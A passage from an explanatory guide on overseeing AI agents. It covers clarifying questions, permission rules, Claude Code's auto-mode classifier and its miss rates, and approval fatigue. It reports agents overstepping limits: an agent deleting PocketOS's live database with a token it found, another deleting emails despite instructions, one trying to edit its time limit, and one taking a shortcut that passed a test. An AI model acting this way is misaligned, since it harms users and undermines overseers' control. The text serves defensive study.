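They report that silent assumption was the most common of the three when the agent had only one reply, but they give no rates. It is also the hardest to notice because the agent's message doesn't mention it, whereas a user who reads the message can see an invented constraint and object to it.

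In one case, the original task was to sort a list by its "id" field, and the vaguer version was to "organize" it. One agent asked whether "organize" meant sort, and in which order. Another sorted the list in ascending order without comment. That was a sensible default, since the original task didn't specify an order either, but the user had no way of knowing the agent had made a choice.

The agents recovered between 38.5% and 95.1% of the missing details in conversations of up to five turns. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote correct code for 89.0% of the clarified tasks and 8.9% of the ambiguous ones. Its accuracy fell most on tasks with ambiguous everyday words, to 6.7%. Ordinary requests are unlikely to fail this often, because Li and colleagues made the tasks unsolvable without assumptions and accepted only code that met the original requirements. The ranking of agents is less reliable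 because two of the paper's tables report identical numbers for different measures.

### Four checks before the work starts

An agent won't mention the assumptions it makes silently, so the user has to ask it to state how it understands the task. Four requests do this, and a single message can contain all of them.

| Request | Sign of a misunderstanding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| "Restate the task without using my verbs." | The agent writes "delete" where the user meant "archive", or describes a wider job. | The agent repeats the user's ambiguous word, or swaps it for another vague one. |
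| "List what you are assuming because I didn't tell you." | The list contains something false, or a choice the user never knew was open. | The agent leaves out a reading that it never recognised as a choice. |
| "Name everything you will change, send or delete." | A folder, a recipient or a type of record appears that the user did not expect. | The agent names a category, such as "outdated files", and the user pictures different files. |
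| "Show me the plan and mark the first step you can't undo." | A step is missing, or an irreversible step comes before the check it depends on. | Every step looks sensible, but a word inside one of them has the wrong meaning. |

Asking the agent to restate the request is the quickest check, but also the easiest to pass by accident. If the agent says "You would like me to clean up your Gmail," the user can't tell what it plans to do. A user who wanted old messages archived would notice the mistake immediately if it said "I will permanently delete every message older than a year." It helps to insist that the agent name operations the software can perform, because "archive" and "delete" are separate commands and "clean up" could mean either.

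The list of assumptions shows what the agent has added to the instruction. If the list contains a problem, the user should resolve it immediately, because the agent may mention a problem and still ignore it. In one run described by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 noted that a document was labeled "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content anyway. In some of their tasks, the problem appeared only after work had begun. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received the warning sign from one of its tools.

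Naming the changes moves the discussion from intentions to consequences. The plan also shows the order of events. In the flight example, it would have shown that the cancellation came before the search for a new seat.

Asking for a plan may also prompt the agent to ask more questions. Pu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 incomplete office tasks and compared ways of prompting it. With explicit planning, it asked at least one question in 80% of runs, compared with 73% under the simplest method, and it asked more questions in those runs (an average of 2.5 rather than 1.8). But it completed about 37% of the tasks with planning and 40% without. No one reviewed the plans, so the experiment can't show how much a careful reader would have gained from them.

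The four checks are inferred from how agents fail, and their effect on error rates is unknown. They are worth the time when an action is hard to reverse or affects other people. For small jobs, naming the changes is usually enough. None of the checks guarantees that the agent will do what it wrote, and during a long run it may lose track of an instruction it restated correctly at the start.

### A plan that looks right

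Suppose the membership secretary of a charity asks an agent to "remove the duplicates from the member list before Friday's mailing". The list has 2,140 rows. Some people filled in a second form when they renewed, and the secretary wants one row per person.

The agent restates the task as removing duplicate entries so that nobody receives two letters. It says it is assuming that the spreadsheet is current and that the newest row is the correct one. It plans to make a backup, find the duplicates, keep the newest row of each set, delete the others and report the total. The secretary reads this quickly and finds nothing wrong, since there is a backup, the order is sensible and the goal sounds right.

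Before approving, the secretary asks, "Which rows will be deleted, and how many? Search the list, but don't change anything yet." The agent finds 312 rows. The first belongs to a woman whose husband is also a member, and several others belong to students in the same hall of residence.

The secretary had expected about 40 duplicates. Because the request mentioned a mailing, the agent had taken "duplicate" to mean a second row with the same address, which would make sense for sending one letter per household. The secretary meant a second row for the same person. The agent's restatement of the request and every step of its plan fitted both meanings, and the agent didn't list its definition among its assumptions because it hadn't treated the definition as a choice. If the secretary had approved the plan, about 270 people would have lost their membership records.

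The secretary now defines a duplicate as two rows with the same name and date of birth. The agent searches again and finds 37 duplicates, few enough to read one by one.

The concrete question worked because the agent had to apply its definition to the data. Asking it to search matters because an agent asked only for a number may estimate it. Asking for the rows matters too, because a wrong definition can produce a plausible total.

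The answer to this question shows what the agent will delete but not what it has overlooked, such as a member whose name is spelled differently on each form. The secretary can test for this by looking in the list for a duplicate they already know about.

Similar questions work for other jobs. Before an agent sends emails, the user can ask who will receive them and read one finished message. Before it changes prices, the user can ask for the old and new prices of five products, including the one with the largest change.

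### When the agent's questions help

Questions from the agent can catch the same errors, but they take up the user's time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, define the value of a question by comparing two futures:

value of a question = expected result if the agent asks − expected result if it carries on

When an agent decides whether to ask a question, it should weigh the benefit of the answer against the burden of interrupting the user. Suppose it must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but could not affect the choice, while asking when the user has to arrive could decide it.

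Pu and colleagues tested whether asking questions helps models complete long tasks. They ran five models on 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. The averages were as follows.

| Type of task | Complete instruction | Incomplete instruction | Incomplete, but the agent can ask |
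|---|---|---|---|
| Using many connected tools (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking questions recovered more than half of the loss on the first type of task and much less on the other two. It helped most when the task could not be done without the missing detail. On 50 such versions of the connected-tool tasks, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's success rate from 14% to 70%.

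Agents that asked more questions did not reliably gain more from them. On the connected-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 asked roughly 168 questions per 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 roughly 81, yet both gained 32 percentage points. Both probably asked more often than they would in ordinary use, because the instructions warned them that critical information might be missing. Without such a warning, the agents in AM-BENCH rarely asked about missing constraints.

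Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) found the same pattern in software tasks. They removed information from reports of real software problems and let one model ask questions before a separate agent wrote the fix. Success levelled off as the number of questions rose, while the share that the user could answer fell. On 250 incomplete reports, the results were:

| Who asked the questions | Questions per report | Problems fixed |
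|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| A small model trained to ask useful, answerable questions | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 0 | 41.6% |

The small model beat GPT-5 by only three reports, so the two did about equally well. But the small model asked the user about 40% fewer questions.

Poor questions may not help an agent. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small question-asking model to agents that handled retail and airline requests. Before training, the model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agents' success rate fell from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training that rewarded questions for narrowing down the user's goal, it asked 1.3 questions per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. When the training instead rewarded questions that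 another model judged to be good, the success rate was 13.2%. The test had only 165 tasks, so the differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a question can seem intelligent without helping the agent complete the task.

Users can influence how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was ready to answer or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, Claude asked the busy user 124 questions and the available user 266. The busy user's answers raised the average share of each task completed by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 25.6 for the available user's. Telling an agent to interrupt only when necessary can therefore leave more of the task unfinished, so it makes most sense for work that is easy to redo.

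Li and colleagues favour putting several questions in one message because it saves turns. But Pu and colleagues count a question with several parts as a fault, because the user may answer only some of the parts, and this was the most common fault they found. A numbered list of short, separate questions avoids most of this conflict, and a user can ask the agent for one.

### Questions an ordinary user can answer

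Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared questions that the simulated user could answer with questions it couldn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do:

| Trait | Answerable | Hard to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for evidence the user has | "Share the stack trace" (the program's record of where it failed) | "What is the middleware execution order?" |
| Asks for an exact value | "Which Python version?" | "What is the optimal version?" |
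| Asks for a small piece | A ten-line script that shows the fault | A description of the whole system |
| Asks for an action the user can perform | Run a test and share its output | A prediction of what would happen after a redesign |

Even for GPT-5, only 37% of questions were answerable by this strict standard, which counted a question only if the complete report contained the answer and the incomplete one did not. Real users may know things they never put in a report, or they may know less than the report contains, especially if a colleague wrote part of it.

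Unanswerable questions waste time and may also make an agent's work worse. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues dropped answerability from the training of their small model, its success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely better than asking nothing. They attribute the drop to such questions cluttering the agent's context, but their other results make this less certain. GPT-5 nano asked almost the same share of answerable questions as the weakened model (about 34%) and still reached 29.6%, so something else must have contributed to the drop.

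The simulated users in these experiments could consult the complete instruction, and their scripts limited them to what it contained. When the agent asked about anything else, Li and colleagues' user told it to "follow standard best practices", and one version of Pu and colleagues' user said that it wasn't sure. A real person may feel awkward about not knowing and guess instead. The agent then treats the guess as a fact, which is worse than making its own assumption because the user seems to have confirmed it.

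Replying "Use your best judgement" is more honest than guessing, but it hands the choice back to the agent. That is reasonable when the choice is a chart's colour but risky when it is whether to delete something. A user who doesn't know the answer can say so and ask the agent to find out without changing anything. If the question is too technical, the user can ask for examples. The membership secretary might not know what to reply if the agent asked which fields form the unique key, but could answer at once if the agent showed two rows with the same address and different names and asked whether they were one member or two.

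Sometimes the agent's question has to be answered by someone other than the user, such as the colleague who owns the data. While it waits, the agent can do the parts of the job that don't depend on the answer, or prepare the change without applying it.

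## Setting permissions and approval points

Permissions protect the user even when an agent doesn't ask before acting, because they limit what it can do. Before a run, the user or the deployer's administrator has to decide what the agent can read, what it can change or delete, which credentials it can access, and which actions need approval, and check whether anyone could undo those actions.

For example, the furniture retailer's administrator can give the archiving agent a database account that can only read two tables and change one field.

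Credentials are easy to overlook. These are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of authority, and people sometimes leave them in ordinary files. An agent that can read such a file can do whatever the credential permits, so access to a folder may also let it delete something in a different system.

Coding agents commonly offer three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets the agent act without asking, an ask rule makes it request approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. Allow rules can be broader than they look. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Many of these rules let the agent run any Python or JavaScript program. This allows nearly everything, since the agent can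 write a program to do what the user would have refused as a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### Written rules and enforced limits

Users can prohibit an action in the prompt or in the settings. The model has to interpret a prohibition in the prompt, and may misread it or lose track of it, while other software enforces one in the settings regardless of what the model concludes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting".

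Written rules do have some effect. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and must answer its permission pop-ups. When a prompt made them check step by step whether the task required the permission, they nearly stopped granting unneeded permissions, but they also refused many that the task required.

An instruction given in conversation can also stop working during a long run. Claude Code's automatic checker, described below, will block a push to a shared repository if the user has written "don't push". But the checker finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code may drop the instruction when it condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore tells users who want a hard guarantee to add a deny rule.

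Even a deny rule that matches the text of a command can have gaps, because the agent may achieve the same thing with a different command. Withholding access is stronger. An agent with no credential for the payroll system can't open payroll records, whatever command it tries.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do when only the user's instruction limits them. The researchers collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authorisation and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task had an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the user had not authorised. In one, the user asked for help with a programming error and told the agent to consult a forum, and the agent posted the user's code there from the user's account.

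Every task also contained pressure to overstep, such as a permitted route that took more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The test environment did not block forbidden actions, but every task could be finished without them. A simulated user answered questions and refused permission for anything forbidden. Each of four models attempted every task once at each combination of two reasoning-effort levels and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs.

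Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs, and in 19.1% of those that completed the task. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when their material contained malicious instructions (17.6%).

Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. This overstates the risk in everyday work, because they built every task around a known failure. They may also have missed some breaches, since they counted only the actions listed for each task.

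Agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1% of runs) as at low effort (19.3%). They overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before completing the task (14.0%) than in other runs (21.6%), and the difference persisted after adjusting for model, harness, effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, though, because a boundary that is easy to notice might both prompt a question and discourage a breach. Agents also often asked too late. In 214 of the 313 runs in which the agent both asked a question and overstepped, every question came after the first breach. Software can avoid this problem by triggering an approval request before the action.

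Some of the breaches would have been simple to block. One agent, asked to find a sales target in its workspace, searched outside it and read a private finance file. Restricting the agent to its workspace folders would have prevented this. Other breaches are harder to block because they look like authorised work. One user asked an agent to send a booking agent the dates of some shows. Sending the complete records would have involved the same tool and the same recipient. In cases like this, a person or an automated check has to judge the particular action.

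### Approval fatigue and Claude Code's automatic mode

Claude Code originally asked its users to make that judgement for most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, is now the default for interactive sessions and hands most of these decisions to a second model called a classifier.

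The harness first allows searches and other actions that change nothing, along with edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse later. Most other actions go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

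The classifier checks whether the user authorised this particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action serves the user's goal. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not authorise a mass deletion on a shared server. A quick first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower pass then reasons about only the flagged actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

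Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass removes most of the needless interruptions but causes more misses. The 17% corresponds to about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. One user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A vague instruction can therefore weaken the automatic check as well as mislead the agent.

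Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

### What a 93% approval rate can show

The approval rate does not reveal how many people belong to the careful group. Suppose d is the share of requests that are dangerous, h is the share of harmless requests the user approves, and u is the share of dangerous requests the user refuses. Then

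approval rate = (1 − d)h + d(1 − u)

If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only those approves 99.5% of requests, and someone who never reads a prompt approves 100%. A user who approves 93% has refused 70 requests, which could include all five dangerous ones or none. Most of those refusals weren't needed for safety, and perhaps the user made them because the agent was about to do something useless. When d is this small, we can learn almost nothing about u from the approval rate.

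In its August 2026 announcement, Anthropic put the rate at 97% and reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The contrast suggests that people read plans more carefully, but plans may also deserve rejection more often, since a safe plan may still not be what the user wants.

Only planted (or "seeded") errors can measure u directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The suspicion of inattention was therefore right, at least for these testers, although the approval rate had not established it.

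The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits approval fatigue, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Having little to lose may have made them careless, while knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful.

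In the published counts, 110 commands got past both safeguards. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused 6 that the classifier had allowed. Auto mode's classifier alone missed 11.0% of all the commands, as the programmer Simon Willison noted, and 12.1% of those that testers approved. These rates are close, so a deployer who used the 11.0% figure for s in the first section's formula would not be far wrong here. But the human reviewers added very little protection, reducing the misses from 116 to 110.

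Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. It did not randomly assign users to a mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The company still recommends that people review the actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

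### Prompts that a person can judge

Besides fatigue, people approve dangerous actions because many prompts give them too little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do to the files (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

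A harmless-looking action can also complete a forbidden sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies detailed invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe, with 20 volunteers assigned to each version of the prompt.

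| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact command details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

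Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. People also took at least twice as long to answer the better prompts as they did to answer the short description, which is practical for ten requests a day but not for hundreds.

In Yan's experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately refused about 60% of those seven actions, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. The plain-language prompts, the short session or the frequency of unwanted actions could explain the gap.

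A second group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group did worse, blocking only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. For access to private information, "never" would have stopped two unwanted actions without blocking any useful one, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Some of the unwanted actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and no real money or data was at stake. Even so, an "ask" rule leaves the decision until the prompt appears, so its protection depends on the user's judgement at that moment.

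### The PocketOS deletion

The agent that deleted the database of PocketOS, the car-rental software company mentioned earlier, was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder described the events the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, soon published its own account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

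The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential didn't work. It decided to delete a storage volume to fix the problem, searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. One call to Railway's programming interface, or API, then deleted the volume, which held live data, in nine seconds. The backups disappeared with it. At each step, at least one party could have prevented the loss or made it less likely.

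| Step | PocketOS, the user | Railway, the infrastructure provider | Cursor, the agent developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task meets a credential error | Run the agent where it has no route to live systems | Keep staging credentials from working on live data | Make the agent stop and report a failed credential |
| The agent finds the token | Keep tokens out of every file the agent can read | Offer tokens that can manage domains and nothing else, and show each token's powers when the user creates it | Block searches for credentials that the user did not supply for the task |
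| The agent deletes the volume | Require approval for commands that reach outside the project, and read the request | Delay API deletions, or require a confirmation that an agent can't give | Block destructive calls to outside services unless the user has named the target |
| The backups disappear | Keep a tested copy with a different provider | Keep backups where the same call can't remove them | Little, once the call has gone through |

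Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab answers that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account, although the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped, because if the domains belonged to the live service, a token for that project could presumably have deleted its data too. PocketOS needed a limit on the type of operation, and Abdelwahab does not describe such a limit for any of the token types listed.

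They also disagree about the backups. Crane said that the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps copies at another site, and both Abdelwahab and Tom's Hardware report that Railway later recovered the database. But a user can't count on such a recovery. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and rental firms had meanwhile faced customers on a Saturday morning without records of their bookings.

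PocketOS had written rules. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and wrote that it had broken it. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of what caused its action. The rule was also about git, a program that tracks versions of code, while the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. A person would see that the same caution applies, but this agent didn't act on it.

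Delaying the deletion required the least foresight of all the choices in the table. Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, and the company extended the delay to the API within days. A delay works whatever the reason for the mistake, even if the user hasn't spotted a forgotten token. The best protection within PocketOS's control was a separate copy of the data.

### Which actions need approval

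The Railway case shows that the same action can be reversible or irreversible depending on how it is done. An action counts as reversible only if someone can restore the earlier state in time, using a copy or a delay that the agent can't remove. Sending confidential information is irreversible because nobody can make the recipient forget it. An action is narrow if it affects only items the user has named, and wide if it affects a live system, shared data, many people or an open-ended set of items.

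*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that approval requests should show whether an action can be undone. Few products make this easy to see, so users often have to find out before the run. Users can also make a deletion reversible by keeping a backup in a separate account, or limit a wide change by trying it on five records first. Either step reduces how much approval the action needs, which leaves users more attention for the remaining requests.

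The table below is a judgement based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It reserves approval requests for the actions where a person's attention matters most. Because the testers approved so many dangerous commands, it does not rely on an approval prompt alone to prevent the worst outcomes.

| | Narrow effect | Wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | **No approval beforehand.** The agent acts and the user reviews the result. Example: editing a draft with a saved earlier version. | **One approval for the whole batch**, after the user has seen the number of items and the list. Example: changing the status of 1,500 customer records. |
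| **Irreversible** | **Approval for each action**, in a request that shows the exact object or recipient, the consequence and the user's original restriction. Example: sending an invoice to one customer. | **Blocked for the agent.** A person carries out the action after a second person has checked the target and the backup. Example: deleting a live database. |

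## Watching a run and stopping it

Permissions and approval points deal with actions that someone foresaw. While the agent works, the user may still have to notice a problem that nobody foresaw, stop the agent and correct it. According to *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, this requires the user to know how the agent tends to fail, see enough of its work, be able to direct it, and intervene in time. Agent products usually offer ways to intervene, such as a pause button, but do less to help users understand what the agent is doing, and a user who can't tell that something is wrong won't know to pause it.

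Small error rates add up over a run with many steps. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, quotes a former OpenAI engineer on agents that get 95% of steps right. If errors are independent, such an agent completes 20 steps without a mistake in about 36% of runs (0.95²⁰). An early mistake can also spoil every step that builds on it.

### Events that deserve attention

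Reading everything an agent writes is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A user does better to watch for a few kinds of event. The following list is a judgement based on documented failures.

| Event | Why it matters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent meets an error or a block and looks for a way round it. | The PocketOS deletion began with a credential that didn't work. | Pause the agent before it tries anything outside the task. |
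| It opens a file, account or system that the plan did not mention. | It may have the wrong target or be exceeding its authority. | Stop it and find out why. |
| It changes a limit on its own work. | An agent built by the company Sakana AI to run experiments tried to edit the code that set its time limit. | Stop it and restore the limit. |
| The number of items is far from what the user expected. | The agent may have given a word in the instruction a different meaning. | Pause it and look at some of the items. |
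| The harness condenses a long conversation. | Restrictions stated earlier may disappear. | Restate them before the agent continues. |
| The next step is irreversible. | This is the last chance to prevent a mistake. | Compare the exact target with the instruction. |

Some of the most useful signals are specific to the job. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. One task was to classify a fly's leg movements in a video. The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, plotted the positions of its left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines don't follow this pattern, an earlier step in the analysis has gone wrong.

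This check catches only some errors. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code runs without an error message and the plot looks plausible. Ryo knew to look for this because he understood both the flies and the software.

Expert knowledge was just as necessary after a run. In another task, the agent had to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off by averaging each fly's values and then averaging across flies. It instead used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps.

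The scientists also had to decide how much of the method to put in the prompt, which is part of the preparation that Passi and Singh call steering. The agent could misinterpret the goal if the prompt was sparse, but a full prompt required an expert to spell out the details, and the team worried that the expert would then be doing the agent's thinking. In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the sparse prompt, but the full prompt used more tokens and so cost more.

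These few episodes, from one laboratory set up to test agents, can't show how common such failures are. The team also reviewed most of the work afterward instead of watching the agents continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what experts need to know than of how well people monitor a live run.

### What people miss while watching

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well people oversee an agent that operates a web browser. They built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into choices such as sharing personal data. Twenty-two participants each did eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's agent Operator on eight others. To oversee it, they watched recordings that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal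 approval, or skip the task if they disagreed. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation about 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when overseeing. Overseers did better on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. But it is unclear how much of the gain came from the overseers. Tang and colleagues had earlier tested Operator by itself, and it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The overseers' results differed sharply between these two groups of designs.

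| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded checkbox | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information made to look irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Optional registration presented as compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Average of the 11 that Operator avoided by itself | 89.9% | 98.4% |

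Overseers almost always avoided the manipulative designs that Operator avoided on its own, but they fell for the other five, where Operator left the decision to a person, nearly half the time. Only about 11 people faced each design in each condition, so one person's choice changes the rate for that design and condition by roughly nine percentage points.

Some of the overseers' success came from caution. They often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, and so avoided a manipulation they hadn't noticed. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did alone, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

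The interviews give clearer evidence of narrowed attention. Several people looked only at the product the agent had selected and missed misleading claims about the others. Two inspected only the browser tab the agent had opened. Eight described switching repeatedly between the plan and the screen, and often missing actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent made its choices, which left them less attention for the page itself. As a remedy, one participant suggested that the agent present its top three options and let the user choose.

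The overseers used fictional personal details and lost nothing by skipping a task. People trying to finish a real purchase might be slower to stop the agent, but they might also watch it more closely because their own money is at stake.

### Whether experienced users watch better

Participants in that study spent about an hour on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience, some with hundreds of sessions. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

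More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic warns that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

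Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, they have become more skilled at monitoring and may be better at judging when to step in.

The same figures are compatible with growing complacency. The 9% is an average across many people, and those who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. If one group accounted for 60% of turns and interrupted 15% of them, while everyone else never interrupted, the average would still be 9%. Users who turn off approval prompts also have to interrupt to stop a bad command they would previously have refused at the prompt, so interruptions can rise without any improvement in monitoring. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks,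 which need more human input.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of the 500,000 interruptions Anthropic sampled, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also held for experienced users, they would interrupt to supply context or corrections in only about three of every 100 turns.

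Usage data cannot show how well users monitor an agent unless it also records outcomes, much as an approval rate cannot measure vigilance. Suppose 2% of turns go wrong and a user interrupts 9% of all turns. The user could be a skilled monitor who interrupts every faulty turn and about 7% of the sound ones, or a complacent one who interrupts none of the faulty turns and about 9% of the sound ones.

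Anthropic has some outcome data from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and better models could explain both changes. A direct test would be to plant faults in running tasks and compare how often new and experienced users stop the run in time.

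### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, the researcher mentioned earlier whose agent deleted her email, is a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini and could message from her phone. According to her posts, which Willison reproduced, she had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent started deleting emails.

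Yue said the real inbox was so large that the harness condensed the conversation, a step called compaction, and lost her instruction. She was not certain of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find but might have missed something.

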